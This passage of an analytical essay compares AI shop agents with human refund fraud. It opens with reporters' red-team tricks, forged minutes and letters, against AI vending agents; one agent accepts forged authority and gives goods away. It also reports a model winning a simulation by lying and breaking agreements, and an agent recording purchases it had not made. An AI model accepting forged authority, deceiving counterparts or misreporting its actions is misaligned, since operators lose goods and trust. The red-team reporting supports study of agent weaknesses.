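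After a week, Anthropic's second version took over, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the AI manager. It ended the giveaway and for a while rejected requests for lower prices. Long then produced a document stating that the business existed to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the staff, along with forged board minutes suspending the manager's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius warned its manager that this looked like fraud. The manager asked for confirmation from a real board member, but after discussing it further with Claudius, it accepted the forged decision, and everything was free again.

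The second version lasted less than two weeks against people who already knew how the first had failed. Barry's fake rule and Long's fake minutes both sounded like official instructions from inside the company, so Long may have built on Barry's success, though Stern doesn't say so. The agents had identified the right defence, which was to check with someone who would know, but they failed because nothing prevented them from changing the prices before anyone had confirmed the story.

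This was still a harsh test. Anthropic wanted the reporters to find weaknesses, and the reporters had their own reason to make the agent fail, since failure makes a good story. The agent also had fewer safeguards than the public versions of Claude, and a customer would rarely send 140 messages to get a free snack.

### What happened to the shopkeeper in 2026

In 2026, Andon Labs repeated the experiment with about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune magazine. They dealt with a new agent, Vendo, whose job was to buy supplies for a conference in Arizona, and immediately tried to break it. One editor used Claude to forge a letter on a hotel's letterhead, with the names of senior staff and an instruction to treat a request as officially approved. Vendo rejected the letter, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. It also refused to buy firearms,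 marijuana and edible insects.

Forged papers had fooled the earlier agent about half a year before, so this suggests a real improvement. But the tests differed. Vendo was buying supplies for an event, not setting prices, and Lichtenberg doesn't mention anyone pressing it for hours as Long had done. Lukas Petersson, a cofounder of Andon Labs, said the machine at Anthropic's office had been doing so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", but his company builds these agents, so he is not a neutral judge.

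Vendo's worst failure came from handling dozens of requests at the same time, not from deception. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made and then bought everything in a rush the night before the conference. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described Andon Labs' store there as losing money fast for lack of customers.

Newer models may also be less inclined to give things away. In July 2026 Andon Labs ran a simulated contest between vending businesses, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 won with a record profit of $11,182. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that the model won by lying repeatedly and breaking 11 agreements, including promises to rivals not to cut prices. The agents it cheated were competitors in a simulation, and it may treat human customers differently. But a company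 that chose its shop agent by profit alone could end up with one that resists customers' tricks and also deceives them.

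## A policy reversal: refunds without returns on China's shopping platforms

Between 2021 and 2025, China's largest shopping platforms let buyers get refunds and keep the goods, often against the seller's wishes. The practice, known in China as "refund only", shows how a generous rule fared when any online shopper in the country could learn about it and use it repeatedly. It isn't evidence of how easily people would talk an AI agent into a refund, because the software behind it seems to have scored orders and accounts without conversing with buyers.

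Pinduoduo, a discount platform, made refunds without returns famous, but JD.com had offered them on goods it sold itself in 2014, and Amazon followed in 2017, according to *2024年电商平台“仅退款”调查报告* (2024), a report by the Chinese e-commerce research firm 网经社 (100EC). These refunds make sense when an item costs more to post back than it is worth, or when it would rot on the way, as fruit would. Pinduoduo started with perishable goods, as TechNode notes, and later extended the rule to everything. It also wanted to push sellers to improve their goods, because the platform had a long-standing problem with fakes, according to *How 'Refund Only' Policies and Shipping Insurance Are Undermining Merchants* (Bao, 2024).

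The main dates come from the Beijing News (新京报) article *买家恶意“仅退款”、商家跨省维权难，“薅羊毛”乱象如何破解？* (2026) and Caixin's *E-Commerce Platforms’ Buyer-Friendly Policies Leave Door Open for Scammers* (2024).

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| 2021 | Pinduoduo lets buyers apply for a refund without a return within 15 days of confirming receipt |
| October 2022 | Kuaishou gives itself the right to decide refunds from the records of buyers and sellers |
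| Late 2023 | Taobao, JD.com and Douyin adopt similar rules |
| August 2024 | Taobao and Pinduoduo make it easier for sellers to refuse or appeal |
| November 2024 | The national market regulator summons six platforms |
| April 2025 | Five platforms announce that buyers and sellers will settle refunds between themselves first |
| February 2026 | A national regulation bans platforms from forcing sellers to give refunds without returns |

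### Who decided and who paid

A buyer applied for a refund and gave a reason, often with a photograph. If the seller refused, the platform could overrule the seller, and later rules allowed it to act without waiting for the seller. A December 2023 rule let Taobao refund buyers based on a shop's quality scores, past penalties and complaints from other customers. The number of refunds that software approved without human involvement is not known.

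Several sellers told Nikkei Asia that Pinduoduo monitored their chats with buyers and refunded the buyer immediately if it judged the seller impolite. In the same article, which KrASIA republished in 2024, a seller of makeup samples said her appeals took seven to ten days and mostly failed.

Sellers paid for these refunds. One seller sued a buyer who had kept 24 bottles of soda after receiving a 50-yuan refund for them. The court dismissed the claim because the platform had made the refund and both sides had agreed to its rules. The seller lost 2,649 yuan in total, including travel and paperwork. According to 网经社, sellers won more of these cases than they lost, but few would go to court over such a small sum.

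This arrangement changes the threshold share. In the earlier example, the shop gained $2 on each honest user and lost $30 on each exploiter, which put its threshold at 6.25 percent. Suppose instead that the platform collects the $2 and sellers bear $29 of the $30. The platform's threshold is then 2/(2 + 1), or about 67 percent. Sellers who gain nothing from the rule have a threshold of zero.

Real sellers may have gained a little if easy refunds brought more shoppers to the platform. Taobao began to bear some of the cost in August 2024, and within a few months had offered over 300 million yuan (about $42 million) to sellers who successfully appealed. Still, a platform could rationally keep the rule long after it had become ruinous for many of the sellers paying for it.

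### How common the abuse was

Chinese courts handled about 500 disputes over these refunds from 2021 to July 2024, with the most in 2023 (249, according to KrASIA). Cases may not have peaked that year, because the count covers only seven months of 2024. If there were fewer than about 100 cases in 2021 and 2022 combined, cases arrived faster in 2024 than in 2023. The figures reflect how often sellers thought a lawsuit was worthwhile, so they are a poor measure of how often buyers lied.

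网经社 also surveyed more than 2,000 sellers. About 8 percent reported a refund-only rate of around 80 percent over the past year, 10 percent a rate of about half, 34 percent about three tenths and 47 percent about one tenth. Only 1 percent reported no refund-only cases. Averaged across sellers, the rate would be about 26 percent.

That is hard to believe as a national average. The makeup seller said refund-only requests on Pinduoduo were about 5 percent of her sales, and a durian seller interviewed in 2026 said his were 3 to 4 percent of monthly transactions. The research firm runs a complaints channel for sellers hurt by these refunds, so badly affected sellers were probably more likely to answer.

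The makeup seller's experience comes closest to a controlled comparison. She sold identical products on Taobao and Pinduoduo and got more refund-only requests on Pinduoduo. Her 5 percent figure is for 2023, when Pinduoduo had the generous rule all year and Taobao adopted its version only in December. This suggests that the rule increased claims, although the two platforms may also attract different customers.

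Even then, a rise in refund claims doesn't necessarily mean that more buyers are lying. Bao describes a seller who cut the price of a neck fan from 29.9 to 9.9 yuan for a promotion. Of 200 orders, more than 20 ended in a refund without a return and another 80 in an ordinary return. The low price may have attracted exploiters, but so many buyers sent the fan back that it may also have been of poor quality.

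In a separate survey of nearly 1,000 consumers, 25 percent said they would use refund-only to "shear the wool", a Chinese expression for taking advantage of an offer. This is a rough estimate of the ceiling share, and it probably overstates the share who would lie, since the expression also covers people who ask for a full refund because one orange was bruised. More than 70 percent had rarely or never used the service, and 13 percent used it often.

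### Lessons, middlemen and heavy users

Buyers taught each other through social media groups, which charged between $4 and $40 for instruction in how to complain about a seller and what to say when the platform called to check, according to KrASIA. Most guides on Western fraud forums cost much more, possibly because these buyers had less to learn. The platform had already published the rule, so a buyer mainly needed a believable complaint.

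Shoppers could also benefit from refund abuse, and add to a shop's losses, without knowing it was happening. On Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, middlemen offered goods from other platforms at 20 to 30 percent off, according to a summary of Bao's article. They ordered at full price, had the goods delivered, claimed a refund without a return and kept the customer's payment. One Taobao customer learned how the middleman had funded her 30 percent discount only when the shop's owner contacted her.

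The known court and police cases mostly involve a few people making many claims, though Bao writes that the abuse was replicating "like a virus". A woman in Shanghai claimed refunds on 399 items in under three months, according to 冰川思想库's *死磕“仅退款”，小商家最后的倔强* (2026). Palat's *Teen jailed for 11,900-order cosmetics refund scam worth $570,000* describes a teenager who obtained goods worth 4.76 million yuan from a cosmetics platform before the platform went to the police in March 2024.

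The total number of claims doesn't show whether a trick has spread widely or a few people use it heavily. Taobao announced in late 2024 that it was blocking over 400,000 "unreasonable" refund-only claims a day. If each claimant filed about 4.4 claims a day, as the woman in Shanghai did, there would be only about 90,000 claimants. If each filed one a month, there would be about 12 million. The criminal cases don't show how widely the trick has spread either, because police are more likely to notice heavy users.

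### Why the platforms changed course

Government pressure explains the timing of the reversal better than growing exploitation does. Officials had met the platforms and concluded that refunds without returns must end by July, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bloomberg Law's *Chinese E-Commerce Platforms to End Refund-Without-Returns* (2025). Taobao, JD.com, Pinduoduo, Douyin and Kuaishou then all announced their changes on the same Tuesday in April 2025, as Caixin's *E-Commerce Giants’ Refund U-Turn* (2025) reports. If exploitation had made the policy unprofitable, each platform would probably have dropped it when its own losses became too large.

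The officials were concerned about more than fraud. When the market regulator summoned the platforms in November 2024, it objected that their refund rules squeezed sellers and encouraged competition based on low prices and poor quality. Chen's *Why Beijing has put e-commerce sector’s ‘refund-only’ policy and PDD under scrutiny* quotes the lawyer Wu Libin, who accuses platforms of using their dominance to attract consumers at sellers' expense, a complaint that applies even when buyers are honest.

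Competition helps explain why the rule lasted. Caixin reports that the revenue of Pinduoduo's parent company grew by 44 percent in the third quarter of 2024, compared with about 5 percent at Alibaba and JD.com. The parent also owns the overseas platform Temu, so it is unclear from these figures how much easy refunds contributed. But rivals that believed buyers would leave for Pinduoduo had a reason to copy the rule and to avoid being the first to drop it. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, which an outside authority can resolve by making all the platforms stop at once, so that none has to risk going first.

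Sellers' protests had little visible effect at first. In March 2023, dozens of sellers flooded shops on Pinduoduo with orders and refund requests, and one shop closed within hours of opening. Three more large platforms adopted the refund-without-return rule later that year.

The platforms acted partly on their own initiative. Taobao tightened its rule in August 2024, about eight months after adopting it, by letting well-rated shops negotiate with buyers and using a model to spot abnormal refund behaviour. Cao Lei, the director of 网经社's research centre, said that refund-only cases peaked in July 2024 and that platforms began to adjust in August, after complaints from businesses and regulators. If he is right, cases had already peaked before the platforms gave up the general rule, and more selective generosity may have been workable.

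Exploitation probably contributed to the reversal through sellers, who complained about their losses until the government acted. This partly supports the worry about generous agents, but the sellers had never chosen to be generous. The case does not show whether a company that pays for its own concessions would have ended the policy sooner or kept a cheaper version of it.

### Refunds under a new name

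*网络交易平台规则监督管理办法* (国家市场监督管理总局、国家互联网信息办公室, 2025), a joint regulation by China's market and internet regulators, took effect on February 1, 2026. It bans platforms from forcing sellers, openly or in disguise, to give refunds without returns. If a platform eases one side's burden of proof, it must take steps to identify and stop people who abuse this. A seller or buyer who appeals a decision made only by AI or similar technology can demand that a human decide.

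Nine months later, 路 and 隋 (2026) asked sellers what had changed and reported their answers in *“仅退款”换马甲？* on China National Radio's website. Some platforms had renamed the service "refund first" or "refund without return", but they still refunded the buyer and left the seller to recover the goods. The durian seller, Mr Cheng, had not noticed a clear fall in such claims.

In late April 2026 a buyer sent Cheng a photograph of a durian that was mouldy on one side and unspoiled on the other. Cheng thought this was implausible for chilled fruit that had arrived the next day, but the buyer refused to film it. The platform approved a refund of 190.71 yuan (about $28) at around 10:50 a.m. Cheng appealed with a video of the fruit being packed, and the platform had rejected it by about 11:30.

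Cheng travelled twice to the neighbouring province, searched rubbish bins until he found his packaging, and went to the police. The buyer admitted faking the photograph and spent seven days in detention. The platform reconsidered only after that. Cheng got his money back, along with 1,000 yuan in compensation, which he gave to charity. He had spent more than 5,000 yuan on the case.

The platform told him that it had trusted the photograph because the account was new and had no record of malicious refunds. This is the most damaging way to miss a returning exploiter, because a repeat offender would open a new account, and the platform treated the lack of history as a reason to trust the buyer.

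By autumn 2026 the disputes involved much more than fruit. One platform refunded a buyer who had complained about the temperature of two freezers worth 4,070 yuan. When the seller tried to get the freezers back, the buyer claimed to have destroyed them, but the seller found them running in the buyer's kitchen. Requiring a return does little more to prevent abuse if nobody checks the parcels. In another case, a buyer returned a packet of cotton swabs in place of a Bluetooth speaker. A parcel station accepted the package, the system marked it as received, and the platform automatically paid the refund before the seller had opened the package.

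### AI-made photographs of damage

Faking a photograph used to take some skill, but anyone can now use an AI tool to add mould to a durian or a crack to a plate. A clothing seller, Li Ran, agreed to refund a buyer on the condition that the buyer first cut up the garment. The buyer sent a photograph, but it looked wrong to Li because a bow and a pattern were missing. When she listed the errors, the buyer withdrew the request, then filed it again the next day, and the platform paid despite her refusal. 肖 (2026), in *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, also cites a lawyer who explains that sellers struggle to prove such fakes because platforms often compress uploaded images, which can remove information about their origin.

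仝 (2026), in *用AI修图造假，问商户退款索赔？*, found that some platforms' systems still approve refunds automatically after the seller has identified a fake image. According to OECD's *Taobao and Tmall Deploy AI to Combat Fraudulent Refunds with Fake Images* (2026), Taobao and its sister platform Tmall introduced a model in January 2026 that helps sellers recognise and report suspicious images, but it can't help much if the person deciding the claim ignores the result.

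People also seem to be selling lessons in using AI to get false refunds. 快科技's *AI造假骗单坑哭无数商家* (2026) reports that they do so openly and that gangs divide up the work of registering accounts, making evidence and filing claims. It gives no seller's name, price or number of pupils, so it is weak evidence of how far the technique has spread. An August 2026 article in Practical Ecommerce's *Fraud Prevention* section says its author knows of no reliable figures for how common such fraud is among American shoppers either.

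The best-documented case is from Hengshan, a county in Hunan province. In four months, a man surnamed Tan placed more than 100 orders, mostly for durians, used AI to make the fruit look rotten, claimed refunds and resold the fruit. The police found 75 phones in his home. A court valued the goods at over 16,000 yuan and sentenced him to a year in prison and a 5,000-yuan fine, according to 羊城晚报's *全县都网购不到榴莲、车厘子，商家拒绝发货！* (2026). The judge said the usual sentence would have been six to nine months, possibly suspended, but Tan had a fraud conviction from 2024.

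Platforms marked Tan's county, Hengshan, as a high-risk area, and for a time sellers would not send durians or cherries to anyone there because they could not tell which customers were cheating. One exploiter who keeps changing accounts may harm a shop more by causing it to turn away honest customers than by taking refunds.

### Which claims a person should check

Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, proposes a tiered review. Software would make the first decision on ordinary small claims, while people would use the packing video and delivery records to examine large claims and those from frequent claimants or new accounts. Chen Yinjiang, of a consumer-law research association, also proposes varying the checks by the type and price of the goods.

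Simple arithmetic supports the idea. Suppose a human check costs 10 yuan and always exposes a false claim. Checking claims of 190 yuan saves money if more than one in nineteen is false, while checking claims of 20 yuan saves money only if more than half are false. But this assumes that the same party pays for both the check and the refund. If the platform pays for the check and the seller pays for the refund, the platform saves 10 yuan every time it skips a check. Chen similarly complains that platforms cut their review costs by shifting them to sellers.

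The proposal's triggers would also catch different people. Tan's orders averaged about 160 yuan at most, so a check on large claims might have missed him. If he used a different account on each of his 75 phones, each account averaged fewer than two orders, and a limit on frequent claims would have missed him too. A check on new accounts might have caught him, as it would have caught the durian buyer, but it would also delay refunds for honest newcomers. The police found Tan by tracing internet addresses and comparing data across orders. A shop's AI agent would also need to recognise the same person behind several accounts before a tiered review could do much to stop him.

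Even heavy use of a single account can take years to spot. In November 2026 police in Xi'an announced the arrest of a woman who had placed over 400 snack orders on the grocery platform Hema in three years without paying for any of them.

### L.L.Bean pays for its own promise

The American outdoor retailer L.L.Bean had a similar problem with a return guarantee that it paid for itself. For about a century it accepted returns without a time limit. In February 2018 its executive chairman, Shawn Gorman, wrote to customers that a small but growing number were stretching the guarantee beyond its original intent. Some wanted refunds for things they had worn out over many years, and others returned items bought at yard sales. The company now allows a year for returns, with proof of purchase, and still tries to reach a fair solution if an older product is defective.

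L.L.Bean and the Chinese platforms both kept giving refunds but narrowed a generous rule after some customers had used it in unintended ways. Neither published the share of customers who did so. L.L.Bean's statement fits the idea of a threshold better, because the company paid for the returns and changed the rule without an order from a regulator. A small minority of customers can be enough to prompt such a change when each old pair of boots costs the shop a full refund. But the statement is the company's own explanation for an unpopular decision, and L.L.Bean may also have had other reasons to cut costs.

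L.L.Bean's customers hardly needed an exploit technique, since they could read the guarantee and take their boots back to a store. The Chinese buyers needed a convincing photograph or complaint, but they did not have to persuade a language model to abandon its instructions. Managers at L.L.Bean and the Chinese platforms could have changed the rule at any time, so the years they took to do it reflect what they wanted and whom they feared losing, and can't be used to estimate how quickly an operator could repair an AI agent once it had decided to.
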